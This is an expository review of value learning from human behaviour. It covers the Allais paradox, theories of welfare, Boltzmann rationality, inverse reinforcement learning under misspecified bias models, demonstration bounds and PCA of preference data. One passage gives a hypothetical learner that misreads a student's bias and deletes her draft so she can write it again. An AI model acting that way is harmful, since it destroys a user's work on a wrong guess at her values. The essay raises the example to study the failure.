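If behaviour can't show which patterns people would keep, an experimenter can explain the issue to them and let them choose again. The best-known attempts use two choices that the economist Maurice Allais put to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1952. In Savage's version, the first choice is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2.5 million in the second.

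No assignment of utilities fits both choices. Let u be the utility of each prize in millions, with u(0) = 0. Taking the certain prize implies that

u(0.5) > 0.1 u(2.5) + 0.89 u(0.5), and so 0.11 u(0.5) > 0.1 u(2.5).

Taking the 10% chance of $2.5 million implies the reverse, 0.1 u(2.5) > 0.11 u(0.5). Savage argued that these choices violate the sure-thing principle, which requires people to ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option they pick. If 100 lottery tickets decide the prizes, 89 of them pay the same under both options ($500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second), so they shouldn't affect either choice. Savage had made the inconsistent choices himself but changed them on reflection. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable, since certainty can be worth something in itself.

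In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put similar choices to 29 people, gave each of them an argument for the position they had rejected, and let them choose again. Violating Savage's principle remained the most common response. The sample was small and the money imaginary, but the finding held up when 147 people at the University of Osnabrück chose for real money. At first, 87 followed the principle and 60 violated it. After reading the opposing argument, 32 of the 60 switched to following it and 33 of the 87 switched to violating it, so the number who violated it only rose from 60 to 61.

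The type of violation did change. Before the arguments, violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its opposite. Afterwards, 50 people followed Allais's pattern and only 11 followed the opposite one, which no one had defended. Reflection may therefore help to sort the patterns, by weakening those that nobody can justify. However, the participants never read an argument for the opposite pattern, and a clever enough one might have persuaded more of them to keep following it.

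Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked about the principle in the abstract and got results closer to Savage's view. In their 2022 experiment, 83% of people wanted their choices to follow it, but 75% of them then broke it. When those who broke it saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices, 16% gave up the principle, and about half did neither. The argument a person hears, and how abstract it is, can therefore affect what she would endorse on reflection. Anchoring on a random number probably doesn't have this problem, because there is so little to say in its favour.

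### Which choices should count?

Economists and philosophers disagree about how to treat choices like these, and anchoring and loss aversion illustrate most of their differences. Under revealed preference, every choice counts as an expression of value, and in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed leaving mental states out altogether. On this view, a student who is given a high number really does value the keyboard more, and a mug really does become more valuable to someone who owns it. Revealed preference protects people from experts who think they know better, but it has some odd results. Sotala describes a test in which three-year-olds choose between a tray of five treats and a tray of two, knowing that they will get the tray they don't point at. Many point at the five, so a learner that counted every choice would conclude that they want fewer treats.

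Another view counts only the preferences that a person would endorse. The philosopher Richard Arneson describes these as the preferences she would have after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. This view would exclude the effects of anchoring. It would count her aversion to losing her home, but perhaps not her aversion to losing a mug. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to work out what these preferences would be. Deliberation also can't always produce them. On the philosopher John Broome's account, reasoning creates new attitudes out of existing ones, so a woman who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can realize by reasoning that her preferences are circular, but reasoning alone can't remove one of them.

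Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel wanted a welfare criterion that uses choices without guessing at the reasons behind them. They separate the options from the conditions under which someone chooses, such as a number she has just seen. Roughly, x is better for her than y if she never chooses y when x is also available, whatever the conditions. If a student would buy the keyboard for $15 after any number, she is better off with the keyboard than with $15. If she would buy it for $30 only after a high number, the criterion doesn't rank the keyboard against $30. It also doesn't rank the mug against amounts between $4 and $8 for the mug's owner, provided that owning the mug counts as a condition and not as part of the option, which someone still has to decide. The criterion lets an analyst discard choices made under a misunderstanding, but that doesn't rule out the student's choices, because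 seeing a random number didn't make her misunderstand the keyboard.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) doubt that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences. Much of this work assumes such an agent and holds that psychological errors distort what it wants. Suppose the canteen customer, who takes whatever is at eye level, had perfect attention, memory and self-control. She might still feel more like cake when the cake is in front of her, without breaking any rule of reasoning. Perfect reasoning also wouldn't give the MIT students one correct price for a keyboard, or settle whether a mug's owner should compare selling it with having it or with never having had it. The evidence on anchoring supports this objection about exact prices, but it doesn't show that no choice is a mistake. A student can lack an exact price and still be wrong to base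 one on her social security number.

Psychologists who study ecological rationality, most prominently Gerd Gigerenzer, argue that many supposed biases are rules of thumb that work well in ordinary surroundings. A product's price is usually some guide to its worth, so paying attention to nearby numbers is sensible in most shops. Weighing losses more heavily than gains is also sensible for an animal close to starvation, because losing a day's food may be fatal while gaining an extra day's food is merely pleasant. These arguments defend the habits well, but they are weaker as a defence of particular choices. Ariely and colleagues used numbers that carried no information about the products, and losing a mug does not threaten anyone's survival. Judging whether a rule of thumb works well also requires some idea of what it should achieve, so we still need to know what the person wants.

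Alexey Turchin, who writes about the risks of AI, goes further and argues that values are useful descriptions of people, not objects inside them. A mountain with three summits can be mapped as one mountain or three, depending on how closely the map-maker looks. Similarly, "she has a steady price that numbers distort" and "her taste varies with numbers" would be two descriptions of the same shopper, and the two accounts of the mug would differ in the same way. Turchin also thinks values predict behaviour badly. In a 1973 experiment, trainee priests on their way to give a sermon passed a man lying in their path. About 63% of those with time to spare helped him, compared with 10% of those in a hurry.

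The priests' behaviour doesn't support Turchin's conclusion very well, because a man who hurries past may still care about strangers and regret it by the evening. Descriptions of human values also don't have to be arbitrary, because almost everyone, almost all the time, wants to avoid injury and doesn't want the people they love to die. Any reasonable description would include that. Turchin's scepticism is more convincing about fine detail. Someone who has never compared tea with coffee may have no preference until a waiter asks, and the way he asks may decide it.

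### What each position asks a learner to store

The six products give a rough idea of how much a system must learn under each of these positions. Suppose the system records each price in whole dollars below $64, which takes 6 bits, and describes how the social security number affects each offer with a slope, which also takes 6 bits.

| Position | What counts as one student's values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
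| Every choice counts | A starting price and a slope for each product | 72 |
| Only endorsed preferences count | One price for each product | 36 |
| Bernheim and Rangel's criterion | The lowest and highest price for each product | 72 |
| No inner agent, so only what holds in every context | Keyboard above trackball, rare wine above average | 2 |

The endorsement view halves the reward function, but the learner still needs the slopes to infer a student's prices from her offers. The slopes move into the planner, and the learner must also know that they belong there, which it can't learn from her behaviour. The last row is one reading of the objection from Infante and his colleagues. A designer who also wanted to keep the prices, as preferences that vary with context, would be back at 72 bits. On the ecological view, the learner would also have to know which numbers are informative in which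 surroundings, which is knowledge more about shops than about the student. Turchin's view gives no fixed figure, because a coarse description of someone's values might fit in a sentence, while he expects a complete one to reproduce the brain.

If loss aversion is a value, the reward function needs a rule that losses count double, which takes only a few bits. It also has to specify what the person regards as already hers, which may include a promised pay rise or a seat she always takes. If loss aversion is an error, the reward function can leave all this out and score only what she ends up with.

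### Preferences about preferences and beliefs

People care about what they themselves want and believe. The addict who wishes she didn't crave the drug, for example, has a meta-preference, which is a preference about her own preferences. Neither the reward function nor the planner has an obvious place for a wish that the rewards were different. A designer could treat her future cravings as part of the state and give a higher score to states with fewer of them. This works fairly well for the addict, whose wish is clear.

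Biases are harder to separate from values when a preference depends on a belief. Armstrong imagines a religious believer who wants to keep his faith and avoids sceptical arguments, but is sure that his god would protect him from doubt if he looked into them. He says no when asked whether he wants to doubt his god, but yes when asked whether he wants to learn the truth. A system that corrected his belief about divine protection might destroy the faith he wanted to keep, while one that shielded his faith would frustrate his wish for the truth. The order in which a system dealt with his preferences and beliefs could decide what he ended up wanting.

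Sometimes the apparent error is part of what the person enjoys. A woman may know that roller coasters are safe and ride them for the feeling of danger. Her fear doesn't match her beliefs, so a learner could easily attribute it to the planner as a mistake, but a system that removed the fear would take away what she enjoys about the ride.

People also care about how they came to want something. A man may be glad that he gradually came to love opera, but would resent the same love if he found that an advertiser had planted it. To represent this, the reward function has to score the sequence of states that led to an outcome as well as the outcome itself. With ten possible states, a table that scores each state has ten entries, but one that scores the last five states in order has 100,000. A short rule such as "no manipulation" could replace most of these entries, but it would need a definition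 of manipulation. People disagree about whether ordinary advertising counts, partly because many believe that it doesn't affect them.

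## What happens when a learner ignores, assumes or learns human biases?

Suppose a canteen puts cake at eye level on 16 days out of 20 and fruit there on the other four. A customer wants fruit, but she takes whatever is at eye level, so she eats cake 16 times. A system that learns from her lunches could treat her cake choices as random mistakes, assume a particular bias caused them, or try to learn how she makes decisions along with what she wants. Researchers have compared these approaches mostly on simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check what the system learned.

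### Treating mistakes as noise

A standard way to treat mistakes as random slips in IRL is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person takes better actions more often, but not always. The probability that she takes action a in state s is

P(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(s, b)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect after taking a in s, and the sum covers every action b that she could take. The number β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to perfect rationality.

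In the canteen, if each day counts separately, the formula gives the odds of cake over fruit as e^(β(R_cake − R_fruit)). With β = 1, the difference in reward is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds. The customer took cake 16 times and fruit four times, so the learner infers that cake is worth ln(16/4) = 1.39 more than fruit to her, when in fact fruit is worth 1 more than cake. The more often she makes this mistake, the more strongly the learner thinks she prefers cake. If cake had been at eye level on 19 of the 20 days, the learner would have inferred a gap of ln 19 = 2.94.

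Watching more lunches makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that cake is worth 1 more than fruit or that fruit is worth 1 more than cake, and starts with even odds. Each cake multiplies the odds in favour of the first possibility by e, or about 2.7, and each fruit divides them by e. After 20 days the odds are e¹² to 1, or about 160,000 to 1, that she prefers cake. After 40 days at the same rate they are about 26 billion to 1.

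Developers who train language models on people's ratings commonly use the same formula for choices between two answers. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a system that fits the formula with β = 1 learns a reward of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for the extra length. Training the language model on that reward then pushes it towards longer answers.

### Building in particular biases

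Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner for people such as a smoker who wishes he could quit. The learner infers two kinds of systematic error, hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs, together with the person's preferences. It also allows for some Boltzmann noise.

The test used short walks through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice walks towards the café, comes to the farther donut branch on the way and goes in. Her route doesn't fit a simple preference for donuts, since the other branch was closer, or for the café, since she stopped before reaching it.

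Hyperbolic discounting can explain Alice's route if she doesn't foresee the temptation. Suppose the donuts are worth 6, the café is worth c, and she divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, the nearest donut shop is two steps away and the café is five, so she sets off for the café only if c/6 is more than 6/3, which means c is above 12. Three steps later she is at the door of the second donut shop, with the café still two steps away. She gives in only if 6 is more than c/3, which means c is below 18. The café must therefore be worth between two and three times as much to her as the donuts, even though she ate the donuts. In their version, which has more complicated rewards, Evans and colleagues also found that either Alice's choices were very noisy or she valued the café more, but not too much more.

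Another walker, Beth, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the second donut shop. She may have foreseen the temptation. But if the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The learner can't tell which explanation is right from one walk, so it gives each a probability.

In one case, the same person eats donuts on two walks and goes to the café on the third. A learner that ignores hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers donuts and treats the third walk as noise. Evans and colleagues' learner gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because her detour on the third walk suggests that she was avoiding temptation. When Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, 54% chose the café. The paper gives a margin of 7 percentage points, but that is one standard error. The 95% margin is about 14 points, so the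 answers are compatible with an even split.

People's explanations are better evidence that the learner reasons as they do. When 120 people rated explanations of Alice's and Beth's walks, they rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. These people knew that the walkers had accurate information, and they had seen earlier walks that suggested a taste for the café. In another test without those hints, 71 people wrote their own explanations, and false beliefs and ordinary preferences were more common than temptation. The learner ranked the same three explanations highest for each walk. This agreement shows that the learner shares some of people's normative assumptions, but not that those assumptions are correct.

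The method depends on putting the right biases into the model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner whose model includes only one bias, hyperbolic discounting, might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night. It could then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

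### Learning the planner from data

Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't identify the planner, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which lets a learner combine evidence from many of them. This still allows an anti-rational planner with every reward reversed, so they also assumed either that the learner knows the person's rewards for some tasks or that the person is close to optimal, depending on the version of their method.

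Each task was a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The planner was a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning calculation. When some rewards were known, the network first learned from 7,000 examples of the person's behaviour with those rewards, and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 examples. When no rewards were known, the network first learned to imitate a perfectly rational agent in simulated tasks. Training then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of the person's behaviour.

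Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 simulated people. Six had no noise: one was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically (only one foresaw temptation), one planned only a few steps ahead, and one was overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were the same people with Boltzmann noise. The score is the reward an optimal planner earns by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum.

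| Method | Average over all 12 people | Optimal person | Optimal person with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Exact planning calculation instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

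On average, learning the planner scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher than assuming Boltzmann rationality and 19 to 23 points higher than assuming optimality. Much of the gain over assuming optimality came from people whose behavior was noisy. For the biased people without noise, assuming optimality scored between 83% and 88%, about as well as learning, probably because a learner can tell which square is best as long as the person eventually reaches it and stays there.

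The paper's summary is more pessimistic than these averages, describing the benefit of learning biases as "dwarfed" by the loss from using a network that only approximates planning. The exact calculation did beat both learned planners for all six simulated people without noise. But it scored under 10% for two of the people with noise and under 50% for two more, so its average was well below the learned planners' averages. The gain from learning a planner therefore depends heavily on how noisy people are, which can't be determined from simulations.

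Another test by Shah and colleagues shows that good predictions don't ensure good inferences about rewards. They alternated between training a planner and training rewards, with and without a near-optimal planner as the starting point. For the optimal person, both versions predicted about 63% of moves in new grids. But acting on the inferred rewards earned 86% of the maximum with the near-optimal start and −4% without it.

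### Biases that reveal more than rationality

Because Shah and colleagues' networks were imprecise, their results don't show how much a learner could gain from an accurate model of bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this with exact calculations in small simulated environments. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state for someone who plans perfectly:

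V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The best action maximises the immediate reward r plus the value of the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Chan and colleagues produced each bias by changing one part of the equation. For example, a lower γ makes someone short-sighted, and overestimating the probabilities of good outcomes makes them optimistic.

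They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The learner knew the person's bias exactly and watched her for up to 30 steps to identify which of 64 possible reward functions she had. Surprisingly, every type of irrationality they tried, except their version of loss aversion, let the learner infer rewards more accurately at some strength than perfect rationality did. Optimism gave the best results, followed by a bias they call the illusion of control. That name is misleading here, because at the bias's best setting the person treats the possible outcomes of each action as almost equally likely, which is closer to underestimating her control.

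The canteen example shows why. A perfectly rational customer who wasn't affected by position would take fruit every day, whether it was worth 1 more than cake or 100 more. A Boltzmann customer with β = 1 takes fruit 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more and 88% if it is worth 2 more, so how often she chooses cake shows how much more she values fruit. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments a rational person's behaviour gives no information about which reward function she has, while a Boltzmann person's full policy identifies it completely.

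Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a driver had one of four reward functions, so identifying hers took 2 bits of information. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two cars whatever her reward function was, so the learner gained less than a hundredth of a bit. When she planned only three steps ahead, a strong desire for speed made her overtake by going off the road. Her driving was worse, but the learner gained about 1 bit from it. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

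The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In the canteen calculation, for example, the customer preferred fruit, but the probability the learner gave to this fell from one half to less than one in 100,000 after 20 lunches.

However, a roughly correct model of the bias often helped. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a steep discount and a fixed planning horizon, also did better. These results are encouraging, but each simulated person had only one bias, and the true reward function was among those the learner could choose from. A real person might have different biases in different areas, such as short-sightedness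 about money and overconfidence about driving.

### How accurate the model of a person has to be

Any model of a real person will be somewhat wrong, so a designer needs to know how much a small error in the model can affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model can cause a large one in the reward. If actions can vary continuously, then for any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward parameters the learner infers with a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

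In an example from their appendix, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether she prefers low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality sees her pick 0.9 and infers that she likes high numbers. But if θ is below 0.001, she is about a billion times more likely than the Boltzmann model predicts to pick a number in a tiny window around 0.9, so the pick is strong evidence that she likes low numbers. If the window is 10⁻¹² wide, this quirk affects fewer than one in a thousand of her choices, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her real behaviour and the model is only about 0.01.

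A person with a quirk at exactly the number that the learner happened to see is very contrived, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. They also prove a reassuring result that rules out such cases:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model.

The average on the right covers the states the person visits. The result requires that a single value of θ fits the person's behaviour best. It also requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails.

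Even when both conditions hold, the bound can be loose. Suppose the difference in value between cake and fruit could be anything from −5 to 5, with β = 1. A customer with a difference of 5 almost never slips, so she would choose almost the same way if the difference were 4.9. As a result, c can be at most about 0.0066, and the bound multiplies the error in the model by at least 300. The bound for short-sighted people can also be loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 in the model and 0.98 in the person, it allows a divergence of up to 500, which is too large to be useful.

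Their experiments went better than one would expect from these numbers. In simulated grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, the error in the learned reward grew fairly slowly as the assumed model of the human got worse. They also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They trained a network to imitate all ten together and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this policy, the learner's error about the pad's location shrank, with no sudden failures. Only this experiment used errors from real people, but the unknown part of the reward was a single number, the pad's location. A learner would have many more ways to go wrong with a reward function as complicated as a person's values.

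Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors do no harm if the learner has unlimited data and there are finitely many states and actions. Their weaker standard of success requires the learned reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

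| What the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong value of β |

Boltzmann rationality is therefore a fairly safe assumption about someone who makes many kinds of mistakes but still chooses the best action in each situation more often than any particular wrong one. It is unsafe when a bias makes one wrong action the most common choice in some situation. This happens with the canteen customer on cake days, when she takes cake even though taking fruit would be best. Anchoring, addiction and procrastination could easily have the same effect.

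Both guarantees also require the learner to know the person's discount factor and how her actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate expected small errors in these to do little harm, but left the question open. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that this can't be guaranteed. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies identically. However small the error in the discount factor, a learner using any of the standard models isn't guaranteed to find a reward function less than 0.5 from the true one, and two reward functions that far apart have almost nothing in common. The same is true of errors about how actions affect the world, but a wrong value of β remains harmless.

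A simple example shows why the discount factor matters. Suppose a room gives a person 99 points when she enters and takes away 100 when she leaves one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99 points when she enters, so the payments cancel and the room doesn't affect her behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.98, the room is worth 99 − 98 = 1 point. If the payments were ten thousand times larger, it would be worth 10,000 points and could outweigh everything else she cares about. A learner that assumes 0.99 can't infer from her behaviour whether her reward function contains such payments, and if it guesses wrong, a slightly different discount factor can make the mistake very large. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so an error of 0.01 would not be unusual.

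Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward. Doubling every reward can move the parameters far without changing which actions are best, while two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together but make opposite actions best. Skalse and Abate add that in most real problems, many reward functions fit the data equally well, which violates the first of Hong and colleagues' conditions.

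These criticisms are fair, but the 2024 theorems concern the worst case. They show that a learner can't guarantee a good answer, which doesn't mean it will usually get a bad one. The worst cases involve reward functions with huge positive and negative rewards that almost cancel, and human values probably contain few of those. People dread a cold swim and feel glad afterwards, but neither feeling outweighs everything else in their lives. A designer could exclude such reward functions, and Skalse and Abate agree that this might avoid some of their negative results. But the restricted set must still contain the person's true reward function, so the designer has to know something about the form of human values before the learner observes any behaviour.

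## How does the number of dimensions of value change the data a learner needs?

A designer could assume that human values depend on a particular number of separate quantities. If the reward function is a weighted sum of features, this is the number of features, k. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the standard result on how k affects the amount of data needed. The learner in the paper watches an expert perform a task, such as driving on a motorway, and then has to perform it about as well.

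### How many demonstrations are enough

In this setting every feature lies between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so no step earns more than 1 point. With a discount factor of γ, Abbeel and Ng prove that

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough for the learner's total reward to come within ε of the expert's, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The learner doesn't have to find the expert's true weights. It adds up how much of each feature the expert collects, discounting later steps, and looks for a policy that collects the same amounts. If all k totals match, the learner and the expert earn the same reward whatever the weights are. To find such a policy, the learner picks the weights under which the expert beats all the learner's earlier policies by the widest margin, finds the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is below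 ε. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares choosing the weights to training a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's.

The demonstrations are therefore needed only to estimate k averages. Halving the error in an average takes four times as many samples, which is why the formula squares ε. The factor k appears because Abbeel and Ng treat the k averages as the coordinates of a point and want the learner's point to lie within ε of the expert's. If every coordinate is off by e, the distance is √k × e, so each average has to be √k times more accurate, which takes k times as many demonstrations. The logarithm accounts for the chance that at least one of the k averages is far off.

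With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 120 million demonstrations for ten features and 21 billion for 1,000 features.

### The bottleneck argument

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post, uses these two figures to argue that nobody could learn values that took 20 billion demonstrations, and concludes that human values are learnable only because evolution routed motivation through a few narrow channels. Such channels would let a small genetic change alter one part of behaviour without disturbing the rest. If a person's brain registers a thousand things that matter to her but condenses them into ten signals before they affect what she does, a learner only has to work out how she responds to the ten signals. According to the bound, this cuts the number of demonstrations by a factor of nearly 200.

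The author is confident about the direction of the argument but not about the numbers, and doesn't say exactly which channels are involved. The author cites the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who describes an innate "steering system" in the brain that would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to write down. Someone would still have to map that system, and the author accepts that a mistake in the mapping could be fatal.

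The post also treats the inconsistency of human values as good news, because lossy compression would produce it. Compression can explain some inconsistencies. For example, if one of the ten signals shows that birds are in danger but not how many, people will offer about the same amount to save any number of them. It explains others, such as framing effects, less well. Someone who always followed the same ten signals would rank every pair of options in a stable order, even if the order ignored things she ought to notice. Framing effects require the signals themselves to change with the wording, which compression alone doesn't cause.

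A commenter doubts that the genetic bottleneck does anything to make human values simple. Any effective learning algorithm, including the brain's, needs a strong bias towards simple solutions, so values might turn out fairly simple even without narrow channels. The commenter adds that neither a small genome nor simple innate rewards guarantee simple values.

### What the bound leaves out

With γ = 0.99, a policy can earn up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100 points, so ε = 0.1 is a tolerance of 0.1%, not 10% as the post describes it. A 10% tolerance means ε = 10, which lowers the bound by a factor of 10,000, to about 12,000 demonstrations for ten features and 2.1 million for 1,000. If each demonstration covered 100 decisions made one second apart, the demonstrations would take about three weeks of someone's waking life for ten features and ten years for 1,000.

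Even these figures are the number of demonstrations that suffice, though the post treats them as the number a learner needs. In Abbeel and Ng's own experiments, the learner needed far fewer. One task used a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, with one feature per region. At a tolerance of 10 points, the bound is about 100,000 demonstrations, but the learner came close to the expert's performance after a few. In a driving simulator with 15 features, the learner could copy each of five driving styles from a single two-minute demonstration of that style, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. This second result is weaker evidence, because the researchers judged the driving by eye and chose the best of the learner's policies themselves.

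The dependence on k is also much weaker than the post assumes. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a bound for a similar learner in which k appears only inside the logarithm:

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

where ε′ is at most a third of ε. They look at the largest error in any single total instead of combining all the errors. Since the weights add up to 1, the error in the reward can't be larger than that.

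| Bound | Tolerance ε | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Syed and Schapire | 0.1 | 110 million | 190 million |
| Abbeel and Ng | 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire | 10 | 11,000 | 19,000 |

Going from ten features to 1,000 now multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 1.8 rather than 177. Even a million features would take about 32,000 demonstrations at the looser tolerance. Syed and Schapire believe that the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's learner. If so, the 21 billion figure reflects how Abbeel and Ng wrote their proof and has little to do with how hard values are to learn.

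Both bounds assume that the designer already has the right list of features. If ten of 1,000 listed candidates matter, identifying those ten takes only about 78 bits. Features missing from the list are the harder problem. Syed and Schapire's theorem accounts for them with an error term, 2ε_R/(1 − γ), where ε_R is the largest part of the reward at any step that the features can't express. With γ = 0.99, an unexpressed part worth 0.05 points adds 10 points to the error. This equals the whole 10% tolerance, so the theorem can't guarantee an error within it however many demonstrations the learner sees.

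A more basic problem is that neither bound is about finding out what someone wants. If Abbeel and Ng's learner watches the canteen customer who wants fruit but takes cake on 16 days out of 20, it will match her totals and take cake on about 16 days. As Syed and Schapire observe, the original guarantee means that the learner does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". Their own learner can do better than the person it watches if the designer specifies beforehand which features are good and which are bad. If the designer says that fruit is good and cake is bad, it will take fruit every day. But the designer's labels are a normative assumption, and the learner would choose the same lunches if it had never seen the customer.

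A learner that has to recover the weights themselves does need more data as k grows. At 8 bits per weight, it needs at least 80 yes-or-no answers for 10 weights and 8,000 for 1,000, unless it can guess some weights in advance. The post's claim that fewer dimensions help is therefore correct. But a questionnaire with 8,000 questions is long but possible, so the argument doesn't establish that values *must* be low-dimensional for anyone to learn them.

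The post suggests a way to estimate how many dimensions people's values have. A researcher would ask people to compare pairs of options that involve their values, and measure how well a model predicts the next answer after N comparisons. If values have about ten dimensions, the improvement in predictions should tail off at around N = 150. For k dimensions, the post estimates that this happens somewhere between k log k and k² comparisons, up to unknown constants, so with 1,000 dimensions it should happen after thousands of comparisons at the earliest.

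### Principal components of preference data

Nobody seems to have run exactly that test, but Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) come close in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They used 550,000 pairs of answers to prompts. In each pair, a person or a GPT model had marked one answer as better. A language model turned each answer into a list of numbers (2,048 for the smaller model they tested). They subtracted the rejected answer's list from the preferred one's and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which these differences vary most, in descending order of variation.

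The first component, used alone as a reward function, picked the better answer 73.5% of the time on a standard benchmark, compared with 73.3% for a conventional reward function trained on the same data. Most of the best performers among the first 100 components came before number 40, and combining more than 100 helped little further. This suggests that a few dozen dimensions capture most of what predicts these judgements, though the main results don't include the share of variance that each component explains.

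However, a single dimension was clearly not enough. The conventional reward function picked the funnier answer 69% of the time, while the best single component did so 96% of the time. Other components did best on storytelling or scientific rigour. Choosing the best of 100 components after seeing the results inflates its score, but if all 100 had guessed at random on 80 questions each, the best would have scored only about 64%.

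Other results make it harder to infer a dimension of human values from these numbers. Luo and colleagues used only five examples to adapt a mixture of 100 components to a particular quality, such as humour, and the mixture averaged 90.0% across five qualities. A mixture of 100 random directions reached 84.8%, so much of the success comes from the model's way of representing text rather than from the components that PCA found. The smaller model had also already learned from preference data, so it isn't surprising that preferences show up in its largest component. PCA also doesn't determine which end of a component people prefer, so labels are needed to decide whether the reward is w or −w. If raters like longer answers for no good reason, that habit will appear among the components alongside everything they care about.

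### Preferences in a single layer

The bottleneck post also cites *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), which compares the internal activity of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, before and after its developers tuned it to be a helpful assistant. Chaudhury ran both versions on 80 pairs of answers that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, he copied the tuned version's internal activity into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how far this shifted the original towards the preferred answer.

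The middle layers had most of the effect. Chaudhury looked for layers where the size of the change in activity predicted the size of the shift, and only layer 8 of 16 stood out. Its coefficient was negative, so a larger change there went with a smaller shift, which fits oddly with the paper's conclusion. Copying only the four largest components of a neighbouring layer's activity reproduced the full effect, with a score of 161.6 compared with 160.3. The paper's text gives those components about 15% of the variance, and the bottleneck post repeats this figure, but a table in the paper gives 98.6%. If the table is right, copying the four components is nearly the same as copying the whole layer, so it isn't surprising that the effect survived.

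This is weak evidence about human values. It covers one pair of models and 80 comparisons, as Chaudhury acknowledges. Tuning also taught the model to follow instructions, so the change includes much more than preferences.

### Single directions for good and bad conduct

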